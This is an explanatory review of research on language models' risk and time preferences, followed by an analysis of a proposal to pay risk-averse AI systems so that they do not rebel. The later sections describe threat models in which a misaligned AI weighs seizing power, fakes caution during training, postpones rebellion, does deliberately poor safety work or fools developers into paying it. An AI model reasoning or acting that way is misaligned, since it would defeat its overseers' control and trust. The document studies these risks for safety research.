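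Researchers can also see more of a language model's choice than of a person's, because the model gives every possible next word a score, and the scores determine how likely each word is. If "A" scores 2 points more than "B", the model is usually about seven times as likely to answer "A". Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, read these scores directly in models whose internal workings are public. They show that the rule for turning scores into answers is mathematically the same as a standard economic model in which people choose the option whose utility plus random noise is highest. But the equivalence holds for any scores, so it does not show that a model's preferences are coherent.

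### Choosing portfolios

Buchanan and Foster asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and standard deviation. Seven of the models were open, and the other five came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first.

To estimate risk aversion, they assumed a quadratic utility function, x − βx² for a return of x%. A portfolio with an expected return of μ and a standard deviation of σ then has an expected utility of

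μ − β(μ² + σ²)

The estimate of β was positive for all twelve models, so all were risk-averse. It ranged from 0.003 for Qwen 3 (8B) to 0.011 for Ministral 3 (8B), where 8B means about 8 billion adjustable numbers.

These differences are large enough to change what a model recommends. Suppose one portfolio has an expected return of 10% and a standard deviation of 30%, and a safer one has an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%. The riskier portfolio scores 6.9 and the safer one 4.6 with Qwen's β, compared with −1.4 and 3.6 with Ministral's. The safer portfolio scores higher once β exceeds about 0.0057, so the estimates imply that GPT-4o (0.007) would choose it and Claude 4.6 Sonnet (0.005) would choose the riskier one.

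The quadratic curve is only an approximation. With Ministral's β, it peaks at a return of 44%, so any higher return would count as worse than 44%.

The models passed several tests of coherence. When one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk than another, all of them preferred it every time. Their preferences were seldom circular (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A), although Claude 4.5 Haiku's were in about 14% of the relevant tests.

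The models did worse when something irrelevant changed. Given two identical portfolios, most models strongly favoured one label. This does no harm there, but it also affected close decisions. Among the open models, an option's position never decided the choice when one portfolio was better on both return and risk. It decided 14% of choices that traded return against risk, and 42% of choices between portfolios that the model valued about equally.

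Adding a third portfolio that is worse than both of the others should not change how a model chooses between the original two. In practice, it typically changed the odds of choosing one over the other by a factor of about 1.2 for Llama 3.1 (8B) and about 15 for Gemma 4 (31B). Such a change seldom reverses a strong preference but can decide a close choice, so a seller might influence a model by adding a bad offer to the list.

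The wording of the question also mattered. Buchanan and Foster tried two alternatives, a compact list and a version with more neutral words. The table gives each estimate of β and, in brackets, the portfolio it implies in the example above.

| Model | Standard wording | Compact list | Neutral wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 0.0031 (riskier) | 0.0033 (riskier) | 0.0036 (riskier) |
| Qwen 3 (14B) | 0.0033 (riskier) | 0.0039 (riskier) | 0.0021 (riskier) |
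| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.0045 (riskier) | 0.0044 (riskier) | 0.0050 (riskier) |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.0048 (riskier) | 0.0050 (riskier) | 0.0032 (riskier) |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.0079 (safer) | 0.0065 (safer) | 0.0051 (riskier) |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.0091 (safer) | 0.0002 (riskier) | 0.0058 (safer) |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.0114 (safer) | 0.0043 (riskier) | 0.0043 (riskier) |

The estimate for Llama 3.1 (8B) varied more across wordings of the question than the estimates for all twelve models differed from each other under the standard wording. A ranking of small models by caution may therefore hold for only one wording. The estimates for the two largest models in the table varied less across wordings.

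### Newer models and expected value

Many of the models that Buchanan and Foster tested were small or old. Mikaelson and colleagues found that newer models are closer to risk neutrality. For the gamble on 20 tokens, the certainty equivalent was 7.57 for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. They count 9.49 as perfect risk neutrality because a model that refuses 9 sure tokens but accepts 10 switches at about 9.5.

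They think the newer models are more consistent because these models more often calculate each option's expected value and choose the option with the higher one, which is easy when the question states the odds and the prizes. A portfolio's standard deviation doesn't fit into such a simple calculation, which may be one reason Buchanan and Foster found more caution.

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning before answering has a similar effect. They offered small open models a choice between a sure sum and a gamble with stated odds. Without reasoning, the models' choices often depended little on which option had the higher expected value. With reasoning, Qwen3 (4B) switched sharply from one option to the other at the point where their expected values were equal, and it showed little loss aversion.

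Asking for an explanation does not always help, though. When Buchanan and Foster told four small models to explain their reasoning first, estimated risk aversion fell in two and rose in the other two, and all four became more biased towards one position.

Models that are risk-neutral when the odds are stated also may not be when the odds are unknown. Tak and colleagues offered models a draw from either an urn with equal numbers of winning and losing balls or one with an unknown mix. Most models almost always chose the known urn. This preference, called ambiguity aversion, was far stronger than is typical in people. Real decisions seldom come with stated odds, so a model that looks risk-neutral in a test may be very cautious in use.

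Claude Opus 5 is an exception to the trend that Mikaelson and colleagues describe. It was more risk-averse and more sensitive to context than the other leading models. Its certainty equivalent changed by about 1.5 tokens depending on whether it saw the sure amounts together or one at a time, while those of the other three leading models did not change. Claude Opus 5.5 often refused to choose. Mikaelson and colleagues conclude that greater capability does not inevitably make a model risk-neutral.

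A steady attitude is not always a good sign either. *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model may be stable because it does not respond to signals that ought to matter. GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, tended to treat all scenarios as numerical problems, even those with legal or moral constraints.

### How training changes attitudes to risk

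Developers can change a model's attitude to risk without meaning to. In *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024) examined 30 models, which ranged from risk-averse to risk-seeking. They found that training models to follow human ethical standards made them more cautious, and they warn that too much of this training could lead models to recommend too little investment.

Buchanan and Foster deliberately changed a model's attitude. They chose a target β and calculated how likely an agent with that β would be to pick each portfolio. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 (8B) until its probabilities matched, penalising it for favouring one label or reacting to an irrelevant third option. On portfolio pairs outside the training data, a target of 0.0001 produced an estimate of 0.000087, and a target of 0.0045 produced 0.00456. Both estimates miss their targets by slightly more than the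 margin of error, contrary to what Buchanan and Foster write, but the differences are too small to matter in practice.

The training almost eliminated the bias towards one label. However, the more cautious version was more sensitive to an irrelevant third option than the original model was. The experiment shows that a developer can set a model's attitude to portfolio risk. It doesn't show that the model would apply the same attitude to medical treatments or business plans, because the test questions had the same form as the training questions.

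### Are language models patient?

Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, gave models a standard questionnaire with 27 choices between money now and more money later. The discount rates they fitted to the models' answers were between one-eighth and one-third of the human rate, which is about 0.013 per day (k). A payment of $100 due in 100 days is worth $43 today at the human rate and between $70 and $86 at the models' rates.

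This is patient only by human standards, since a savings account would have to pay 16% in 100 days to turn $86 into $100.

A low fitted discount rate may also mean that a model ignores the delay and picks the larger sum. To test whether models take dates into account, Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered them a choice between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years, and sometimes added a deadline. If the deadline is one to five years away, only the $20,000 can arrive in time.

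The small model studied most closely, a version of Qwen3 (4B), chose the ten-year payment 47–53% of the time under these deadlines. This reflected the order of the options rather than indecision, and the size of the later payment made almost no difference. Without a deadline, the model's preference stayed the same when the order was reversed. A stable preference without a deadline therefore does not show that a model can use dates sensibly.

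Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave the same test to 29 other models. The Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini and o3 made coherent choices 95–100% of the time. The smaller Claude models seemed to follow a simple rule that failed with more distant deadlines, so a high score can overstate how well a model reasons about time.

Tak and colleagues found that small models' choices were even less consistent. They offered choices such as $11 today or $25 in a week, with delays of up to six months. Someone who discounts the future should want a larger premium for a longer wait, but most of the models didn't show this pattern. Qwen3 (4B), when reasoning, accepted a smaller premium for longer delays. Qwen3 (8B) was the clearest exception, as the premium it required rose with the delay. A discount rate fitted to the other models' answers would mean little.

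Earlier studies reached different conclusions. *LLM economicus?* (2024) found that every model it tested discounted more steeply than people, over delays from one month to 50 years. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) found that a hyperbolic curve fitted GPT-4o's choices better than an exponential one, as it usually does for people. These studies used different models, sums and delays, so they do not show that models have become more patient over time.

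Telling a model to be patient does not reliably work either. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) instructed twelve models to be either "future-oriented" or "present-oriented". Each model saw eight choices between small sums and had to name the first one in which it would wait for the later payment. Mazyaki and colleagues converted the answers into discount factors between 0.62 and 0.95, so switching between the instructions could change a model's factor by at most 0.33.

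Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini came close to the full change, and both reason before answering. Some models, including GPT-4o, became less patient when told to be future-oriented. The answer format may partly explain this, because a patient model has to give a low question number, and a model that must reply with only a number could easily get this backwards.

Researchers can also change a model's patience by altering its internal activity, a technique called activation steering. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found a direction in this activity that separates short-term answers from long-term ones, then pushed the activity along it while the model ran. At the best setting, the odds of a long-term answer rose by a factor of about 3.4, but pushing slightly harder made the model's writing worse.

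Steering may also affect kinds of questions that weren't used to find the steering direction. *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2026) reports that steering the model with a direction learned from short-term and long-term answers also changed its advice to a user choosing between money now and money later.

### Links between risk, time and generosity

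Changing a model's attitude to risk can also change its patience. Leng and Nguyen, in *Latent Neural Coupling of Risk and Time Preferences in LLMs*, found an internal direction that runs from risk-averse to risk-seeking answers. Pushing models towards risk-seeking lowered their discount rates, making them more patient, and pushing them towards risk aversion had the opposite effect. Among people, by contrast, those who are more risk-averse tend to be more patient.

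One possible explanation is that the models treat a later payment as less certain to arrive, so more caution looks like more impatience. Or the direction might represent safe-sounding answers in general, such as "take the sure money" and "take the money now". Either way, a developer who makes a model more cautious should check whether it has also become more short-sighted.

The same push towards risk-seeking made models only slightly more selfish when they divided money between themselves and someone else, and the size of the effect varied between models.

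### Preference, imitation or prompt?

Some evidence suggests that models have preferences, at least in the sense of stable dispositions to choose. In Buchanan and Foster's standard test, the fitted utility function explained 89–98% of the variation in how strongly the open models leaned toward one portfolio over another. The steering experiments also suggest that something inside a model affects many of its choices in the same direction.

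Models might instead be imitating human caution and impatience, which are common in the text they learn from. If so, the imitation is imperfect, because the fitted discount rates are lower than people's and the link between risk and patience is reversed. Tak and colleagues also found that models asked for less money to sell an item than they would pay to buy it, while people usually ask for more.

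Copies of one model also differ less from one another than people do. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026), agents based on Llama 3.3 (70B) repeatedly chose where to look for food while avoiding a predator. They chose safer places than people did, and their fitted risk preferences varied only about half as much. A developer who used such agents to predict a group's behavior would therefore miss much of the variation among its members.

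The prompt can have a stronger effect than either. When Tak and colleagues told a model to act afraid, it almost never gambled, however good the odds. In one example, the model worked out that the gamble had the higher expected value, then turned it down because the user wanted it to show fear. The model was following an instruction to play a part, so its choices are weak evidence of how it would choose without that instruction.

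These explanations can all be partly true, and which matters most seems to depend on the model. For small models that answer immediately, the wording of the question can change the result so much that it maklittle sense to speak of the model's own attitude. The newest models are much more consistent, but this may come from a habit of solving gambles as arithmetic problems, which might not affect a choice that doesn't look like an arithmetic problem.

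*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) addresses this problem with more open-ended tasks, such as judging how urgently patients need care and deciding how to invest when the market is uncertain. It found consistent risk attitudes in some of the six models tested. For the rest, a developer would learn more by testing the model with the instructions and tools it will have when deployed than by asking it about lotteries.

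### Choices with real consequences

A model that chooses $40 in a questionnaire does not receive the money. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) argue that such answers are only stated preferences because they have no consequences. They had 20 models carry out the tasks the models chose. Models chose the shorter version of a task more often when it was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative. More capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences. The choices had real consequences for the work the models did, but none involved gambles or delayed payments.

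*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) gives another reason not to rely on models' self-reports. The preferences it inferred from models' choices under uncertainty described their later actions substantially better than their stated preferences did.

The choices a model makes in an abstract test may not carry over to real work. *AllocBench* (Wang and Xu, 2026) studied whether agents invest in reusable tools, which take more work at first but save effort later. All four leading models tested chose almost optimally when the problem was described in the abstract, but none did when they had to write the actual scripts.

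Tests with many steps can show when an agent gives in to temptation. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (2026) adapts the Stanford marshmallow experiment, in which children could eat one treat now or wait for a second. In 19,200 runs, about 76% of agents waited until the end, and about half of the rest gave in at the start. But the treat was imaginary, and the models may well have recognised the famous experiment.

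Longer tasks are more realistic, but poor results on them are harder to interpret. In *CEO-Bench* (2026), agents ran a simulated business for 500 days. Heavy losses in such a test could come from short-sightedness or from poor management in general. When the test was shortened to 50 days, every model still finished with less cash than it started with. The models were bad at running the business even over a short period, so their results are weak evidence of how patient they are.

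*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) provides the largest record of agents' behavior with real money. For 21 days in early 2026, 3,505 agents based on a single model traded cryptocurrency with their users' money. The system around the model, including its settings and rules, determined much of what the agents did. Users also gave them written strategies, and an observer therefore cannot tell how much of a risky trade came from the model rather than its owner or the trading software.

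None of these studies isolates a model's attitude to risk or time in a long task with real stakes. To do that, researchers could give many copies of an agent the same instructions and a real budget for several weeks, then randomly vary the odds of one investment or the date of one payment. They could see whether agents become more cautious or more reckless as their money runs out, and whether an agent that plans to wait for a larger payment still waits when a smaller one becomes available. A questionnaire cannot test either, because each question is separate and no answer affects what the model can do next.

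## Would risk-averse AI systems be safer?

Language models mostly acquire their attitudes to risk as a by-product of training. In June 2026, the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill proposed that developers deliberately train AI systems to be risk-averse. Their report for Forethought, a research organisation, is about misaligned systems, which pursue goals their developers did not intend. For example, a system might want only to make paperclips. If its developers would modify it or shut it down as soon as they noticed this goal, it has little to lose by rebelling (trying to escape human control and seize power).

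Thornley and MacAskill suggest that developers give AI systems something to lose by paying them for their work and, after some vetting, letting them spend the money as they like. Developers would also train them to value each extra dollar less than the last, so that the systems would prefer a likely small payment to a small chance of conquest.

### The price of cooperation

Suppose a system thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of success. Success would bring it a vast sum, W, and failure would leave it with nothing. Its developers promise to pay it x dollars if it cooperates, but it thinks there is only a 51% chance they will keep their word.

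Suppose a risk-neutral system has a 50% chance of seizing W if it rebels, and a 51% chance of being paid an offer x if it doesn't. It compares 0.5W with 0.51x, so it rebels unless the offer exceeds about 98% of W. Even if it were certain of payment, it would want more than half of W. People could hardly afford such an offer, and the system would have good reason not to believe it.

Now suppose the system has CARA utility with α = 0.01. Its utility can never exceed 1, so rebellion is worth at most 0.5 to it, however large W is. Cooperation is certain to be better if

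0.51 · (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5

This requires e^(−0.01x) to be less than 1/51, so x must be more than 100 · log 51, or about $393.20. An offer of $394 is enough. If p is the chance of payment and q the chance that a rebellion succeeds, the general condition is

x > (1/α) · log(p / (p − q))

| Chance of payment | Chance that rebellion succeeds | Payment needed (α = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 50% | $393 |
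| 60% | 50% | $179 |
| 90% | 50% | $81 |
| 90% | 10% | $12 |
| 90% | 95% | No sum is enough |

The $394 is the present value of everything the system expects to be paid. At a discount rate of 10% a year, this comes to a wage of about 10 cents a day. Thornley and MacAskill recommend paying tens or even thousands of times more, in case developers have misjudged the system's caution or its trust in them. They would also pay every running copy, because one copy may not care whether another gets paid.

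### How cautious should the system be?

A more risk-averse system is cheaper to deter from rebellion, but it may be more willing to commit petty crime. Suppose a system can cooperate for a 51% chance of $394, or steal $10 with a 99% chance of getting away with it. With risk aversion of α = 0.01, cooperating has an expected utility of 0.50 and stealing 0.09. With α = 0.1, cooperating has an expected utility of 0.51 and stealing 0.63, so the system steals. Raising the $394 payment would not help, because the 51% chance of receiving it limits the expected utility of cooperating to 0.51. Stealing becomes the better choice once α passes about 0.07.

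A much less cautious system might still be affordable. With α = 0.000001, the payment needed rises to about $3.9 million, or roughly $1,000 a day. Thornley and MacAskill think a day's work by a highly capable system would be worth far more than that. So α can vary by a factor of tens of thousands and still be acceptable, which matters because developers cannot set a model's preferences precisely.

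### Why constant absolute risk aversion?

Thornley and MacAskill chose constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) partly because its utility has an upper limit. Under logarithmic utility, which has no upper limit, a large enough prize would always lead the system to take a gamble.

A CARA agent's choices also do not depend on background risk, just as they do not depend on its wealth. If the agent faces some independent gamble Y in addition to its choice X, then

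E[e^(−α(X+Y))] = E[e^(−αX)] · E[e^(−αY)]

The second factor is the same for every option, so it doesn't affect which option is best. A trainer can therefore tell whether a choice fits the target without knowing how much money the system thinks it has or expects to earn, or whether it counts other copies' money as its own. Risk neutrality is the only other attitude to risk with this property.

The proposal relies on the absurd caution about large sums that Rabin's theorem predicts, and a clever system might conclude that it should abandon preferences that rank a 51% chance of $394 above a 50% chance of the universe. Thornley and MacAskill reply that these preferences lack the defects that usually lead an agent to revise its preferences. The preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so a trader cannot use the agent as a money pump.

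Repetition does not undermine CARA preferences either. Samuelson's argument implies that copies of a CARA agent that each refuse a gamble would also refuse it as a group. An agent with Buchak's risk-weighted preferences, by contrast, can refuse one coin flip and accept ten, so many copies of it might agree that they should all gamble. This consistency in CARA agents is a good reason to think that reflection would not change their preferences, but later training could do so without any reflection.

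### How could developers train it?

Developers could include risk aversion in the written description of how a model should behave, or train the model on answers to hypothetical gambles. Thornley and MacAskill also suggest offering the model small gambles for real money during training. They prefer real money to points in a game because money helps with almost any goal. A model might be risk-averse about points but risk-neutral about its ultimate goal, such as making paperclips. But a rational model that knows what money can buy can be risk-averse about money only if it is also risk-averse about what it ultimately wants.

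Their most ambitious method adds payments to ordinary reinforcement learning. The developer sizes each payment so that every unit of reward raises the system's CARA utility by the same amount. If α is 0.01, the system starts with no money, and each unit of reward should add 0.1 to its utility, the payment is $10.54 for the first unit, $11.78 for the second and $69.31 for the ninth. The policy with the highest expected reward also has the highest expected utility, so the same training makes the system both more capable and more risk-averse, even if nobody knows the odds it faces.

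The method has no effect on pass-or-fail tasks, because any agent that wants more money will maximise its chance of passing. Thornley and MacAskill suggest letting the system bet on its own success in these tasks. A harder problem is that an agent that cares only about reward would behave identically, so good behaviour in training would not show that the system values money as intended.

### Does caution carry over to enormous stakes?

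Developers cannot safely offer a system a real chance to seize power during training, so they have to train it on small gambles and hope that its caution carries over to large ones.

Leading models already become more cautious as the stakes rise. Mikaelson and colleagues varied a gamble's expected value from $10 to $10 million. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 would give up about 5% of the expected value to avoid the risk at the lowest stakes and about 15% at the highest. GPT-5.6 Sol's figure rose from zero to about 8%, while two smaller open models stayed close to risk-neutral throughout. This caution is far too weak for the proposal. If the largest gamble were a coin flip for $20 million or nothing, giving up 15% would correspond to an α of about 0.00000003, and the payment in the main example would be about $130 million.

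In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), including Thornley, tested whether training could do better. They trained Qwen3 (8B) on gambles with prizes of up to $100, using α = 0.01 as the target. On their benchmark, RiskAverseOOD, the model then chose between a "Cooperate" option and riskier alternatives at stakes up to 98 orders of magnitude larger.

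Before training, the model chose to cooperate about 2% of the time at the largest stakes. The rate rose to about 70% after it learned to imitate worked answers, and to 52% after it learned from pairs of better and worse answers. With activation steering, it was 39%. The effects were similar in larger and smaller Qwen models and in models from two other families.

The researchers conclude that the caution is not yet consistent enough to rely on. The best versions still took the risky option about 30% of the time, and at that rate a system would have a 97% chance of rebelling at least once in ten independent cases. A separate model trained to grade answers did much better, scoring suitably cautious reasoning above the alternatives in 99.6% of pairs. Recognising the right degree of caution seems to be easier for a model than acting on it.

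### Training a cautious character

In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried to make caution part of a model's character. Thornley worked on this study too. The researchers wrote twelve descriptions of a risk-averse agent, with statements like "I am content with enough". One copy of a model, the teacher, had a description in its prompt. A second copy, without the description, answered 960 open-ended questions about uncertain decisions, and the researchers trained it to answer more as the teacher would. None of the questions looked like the benchmark's menus of gambles.

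The table shows how often four models made the choice that a CARA agent with α = 0.01 would make, averaged over medium, high and astronomical stakes. It uses the best description for each model. The last column gives the result for the best of three methods that trained the models directly on small gambles in the benchmark's format.

| Model | Before training | Character training | Description in the prompt | Best method trained on gambles |
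|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 (9B) | 44% | 54% | 85% | 69% |
| Gemma 4 (12B) | 10% | 86% | 87% | 66% |
| Qwen3.8 (27B) | 19% | 39% | 86% | 43% |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 14% | 91% | 88% | 89% |

All four models could play the character when the description was in the prompt, but only the Gemma models learned it well through training. Statements about what the agent is like worked better than rules about what to do in a given situation. The comparison slightly favours character training because it had twelve attempts per model, while each rival method had one.

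The benchmark rewards extreme caution. In one question, a model with $70,000 chooses between an 86% chance of gaining $28,000 and a 78% chance of gaining $890,000, and loses everything if its gamble fails. The CARA agent takes the first option, giving up about $665,000 in expected winnings to reduce its chance of ruin from 22% to 14%.

Dhoot and colleagues also changed the form of the questions. They hid the choice in a longer document, had the model act through a software tool, gave the odds in words, or asked the model to divide a budget. On these questions, the Qwen models did best with character training, averaging 90% and 95%, while the other methods scored between 46% and 57%. On the Gemma models, the best of the other methods beat character training.

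The larger Gemma model was too cautious despite its high score. It made the right choice every time in the first three of these tests, but in the budget test it never put any money into the gamble, although the CARA agent would always have invested at least 8%. It also refused all 64 gambles in a further test where accepting was correct. The untrained model accepted all 64 when its prompt included the description, so training had produced a cruder character than the one described.

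Training also made all four models more likely to choose immediate rewards. The table shows how often they did so in a set of multiple-choice questions. The third column is the average for the twelve cautious characters, and the last is for an unrelated character, the keeper of a small-town mineral museum.

| Model | Before training | Cautious characters | Museum keeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 (9B) | 55% | 68% | 63% |
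| Gemma 4 (12B) | 25% | 43% | 28% |
| Qwen3.8 (27B) | 33% | 72% | 53% |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 7% | 26% | 6% |

In the Qwen models, about half of the increase also occurred with the museum keeper, so the training method seems partly responsible. In the Gemma models, nearly all of the increase came with the cautious characters. This fits Leng and Nguyen's finding that steering models towards risk aversion made them less patient. Some impatience might be welcome because impatient systems have less incentive to prepare a takeover, but they also find promises of later payment less attractive.

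### Would the caution be genuine?

A system that already had long-term goals of its own could pretend to be cautious during training and rebel afterwards. Thornley and MacAskill reply that risk aversion is simple enough for a model to learn before it is capable of such deception. They cite an experiment in which GPT-4o became risk-averse after a single pass through 32 examples. They add that risk aversion is a broad target, because a system can have any goal, such as making paperclips, as long as it is cautious in pursuing it.

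A model may learn a trait quickly but lose it during the extensive training that follows. In a discussion of Forethought's report, a reader doubted that developers could make superintelligent systems reliably risk-averse. The respondent was also uncertain, and claimed only that success was likely enough to be worth pursuing and somewhat more likely with less advanced systems.

### Strong systems and postponed rebellion

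The proposal cannot restrain a system that is nearly sure it can take over. If the system thinks its developers are 90% likely to pay, no wage will deter it once its chance of taking over passes 90%. Thornley and MacAskill accept this, but hope the proposal will work on the weaker systems that are likely to come first. Such a system would have to allow for the possibility that an apparent opportunity to take over was a test. Developers could pay it to reveal its goals, look for security flaws and help align its successors.

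Critics answer that risk aversion may only postpone a rebellion, because a cautious system could collect its wages until it was strong enough to win. People would also lose a warning, since a risk-neutral system might try to seize power while its chances were still poor, and a failed attempt would be dramatic evidence of danger. Governments would probably take such an attempt more seriously than a laboratory's report that a model had admitted to strange goals in return for $1,000.

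Defenders of the proposal reply that this warning is too dangerous to wait for. An attempt that went far enough to convince sceptics would also have a fair chance of succeeding, and people might still dismiss a failed one as a malfunction. A paid admission is safer, and anyone with access to the model can repeat it. For example, they could give the system some money, tell it to donate the money to a particular charity, promise not to punish it for disobeying, and see what it does.

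The defenders are right that a near miss is a poor thing to plan for. But the critics' doubt that companies would respond well to an admission is harder to answer. A company might retrain the model until it stopped accepting such deals, which would favour models that hide their goals. A very cautious system might also refuse every deal for fear of exposing itself.

### Doubtful promises and rival bidders

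An AI system has reason to doubt any promise of payment, because its developers control almost everything it sees and many users will make it false offers. Thornley and MacAskill suggest that developers actually pay their systems, publish their commitments, and reserve a channel in which nobody makes false offers. A charitable trust with a legal duty to fulfil AI systems' reasonable requests could add assurance. Small wages also help, because a system can see that its developers could easily afford to pay and can observe them doing so many times.

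If developers can buy a system's cooperation for $394, criminals or other AI systems might try to outbid them. Thornley and MacAskill answer that a CARA agent cares more about whether an offer is credible than about its size. If it thinks its developers are 51% likely to pay $394 and an outsider is 50% likely to pay, it will refuse the outsider's offer, even if that offer is the whole universe.

The same reasoning works against developers whom the system does not trust. If the system thinks an outsider is 60% likely to pay, the outsider can win with an offer of about $190, and the developers cannot win the system back by raising theirs. The defence therefore depends on developers being more trustworthy than everyone else who can contact the system, or on the system suspecting that any outside offer is a test.

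### Fear of catastrophe

CARA utility has an upper limit but no lower one, and it falls exponentially as outcomes get worse. Suppose a system has CARA utility with α = 0.01 over the number of blue paperclips minus the number of red ones. A one-in-100-million chance of 2,000 red paperclips lowers its expected utility by about 4.9, while no number of blue paperclips can raise it by more than 1.

A risk-averse AI system might seize power to prevent catastrophes. Thornley and MacAskill reply that paying the system lets it soften a catastrophe, which is nearly as good as preventing one. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a catastrophe in which 2,000 red paperclips are made, and only a successful rebellion would prevent it. Rebelling with a 50% chance of success leaves a 10% chance of catastrophe. Cooperating leaves the full 20%, but in 51% of those cases the system is paid $394 and uses it to make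 394 blue paperclips, which removes 98% of the harm by its own measure. The chance of an unsoftened catastrophe is then 9.8%, so the system cooperates.

This reply assumes that the system would still receive its wages during a catastrophe, but a disaster that harms people could easily prevent them from paying their AI systems. If the system thought a catastrophe would reduce its chance of payment to 40%, the chance of a catastrophe with no wage to soften it would be 12%, and no wage could stop the system from rebelling.

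Thornley and MacAskill acknowledge that a risk-averse system that cared only about human welfare might refuse any instruction that slightly raised the risk of a terrible future, or even try to drive humanity extinct to rule out something worse. They advise against combining CARA with the goal of maximising welfare. They think it fits better with following instructions within limits, because the system would then treat disobedience as the catastrophe to avoid.

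### Work that is hard to judge

An AI system that is cautious with its own money can still take sensible risks on other people's behalf. Hedge funds pay cautious traders in ways that reward them for being closer to risk-neutral with the fund's money, and developers could do the same with AI systems.

Payment could also discourage a system from deliberately doing poor work. Suppose a misaligned system could complete a safety task that would reduce its chance of a successful rebellion from 50% to 49%. A risk-neutral system would require almost 2% of the universe as payment. Thornley and MacAskill calculate that the CARA system would do the task for $1.99.

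This works only if developers can recognise good work, and research on aligning AI is hard to judge. Developers could examine samples in depth, have another system criticise the work, or delay payment until they know more. If payment comes after five years, the $394 offer has to rise to about $633 for a system that discounts at 10% a year, and to nearly $3,000 for one that discounts at 50%, which is still cheap.

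However, larger payments cannot make up for weak checks on the system's work. The system must think good work is more likely to get it paid than bad work is to let it either take over or get paid. Suppose bad work would give it a 30% chance of taking over and, if that failed, a 30% chance of fooling its developers into paying it. Bad work would then give it a 51% chance of getting something it wants. Unless it thinks payment for good work is more than 51% likely, no payment will be large enough to make it choose good work.
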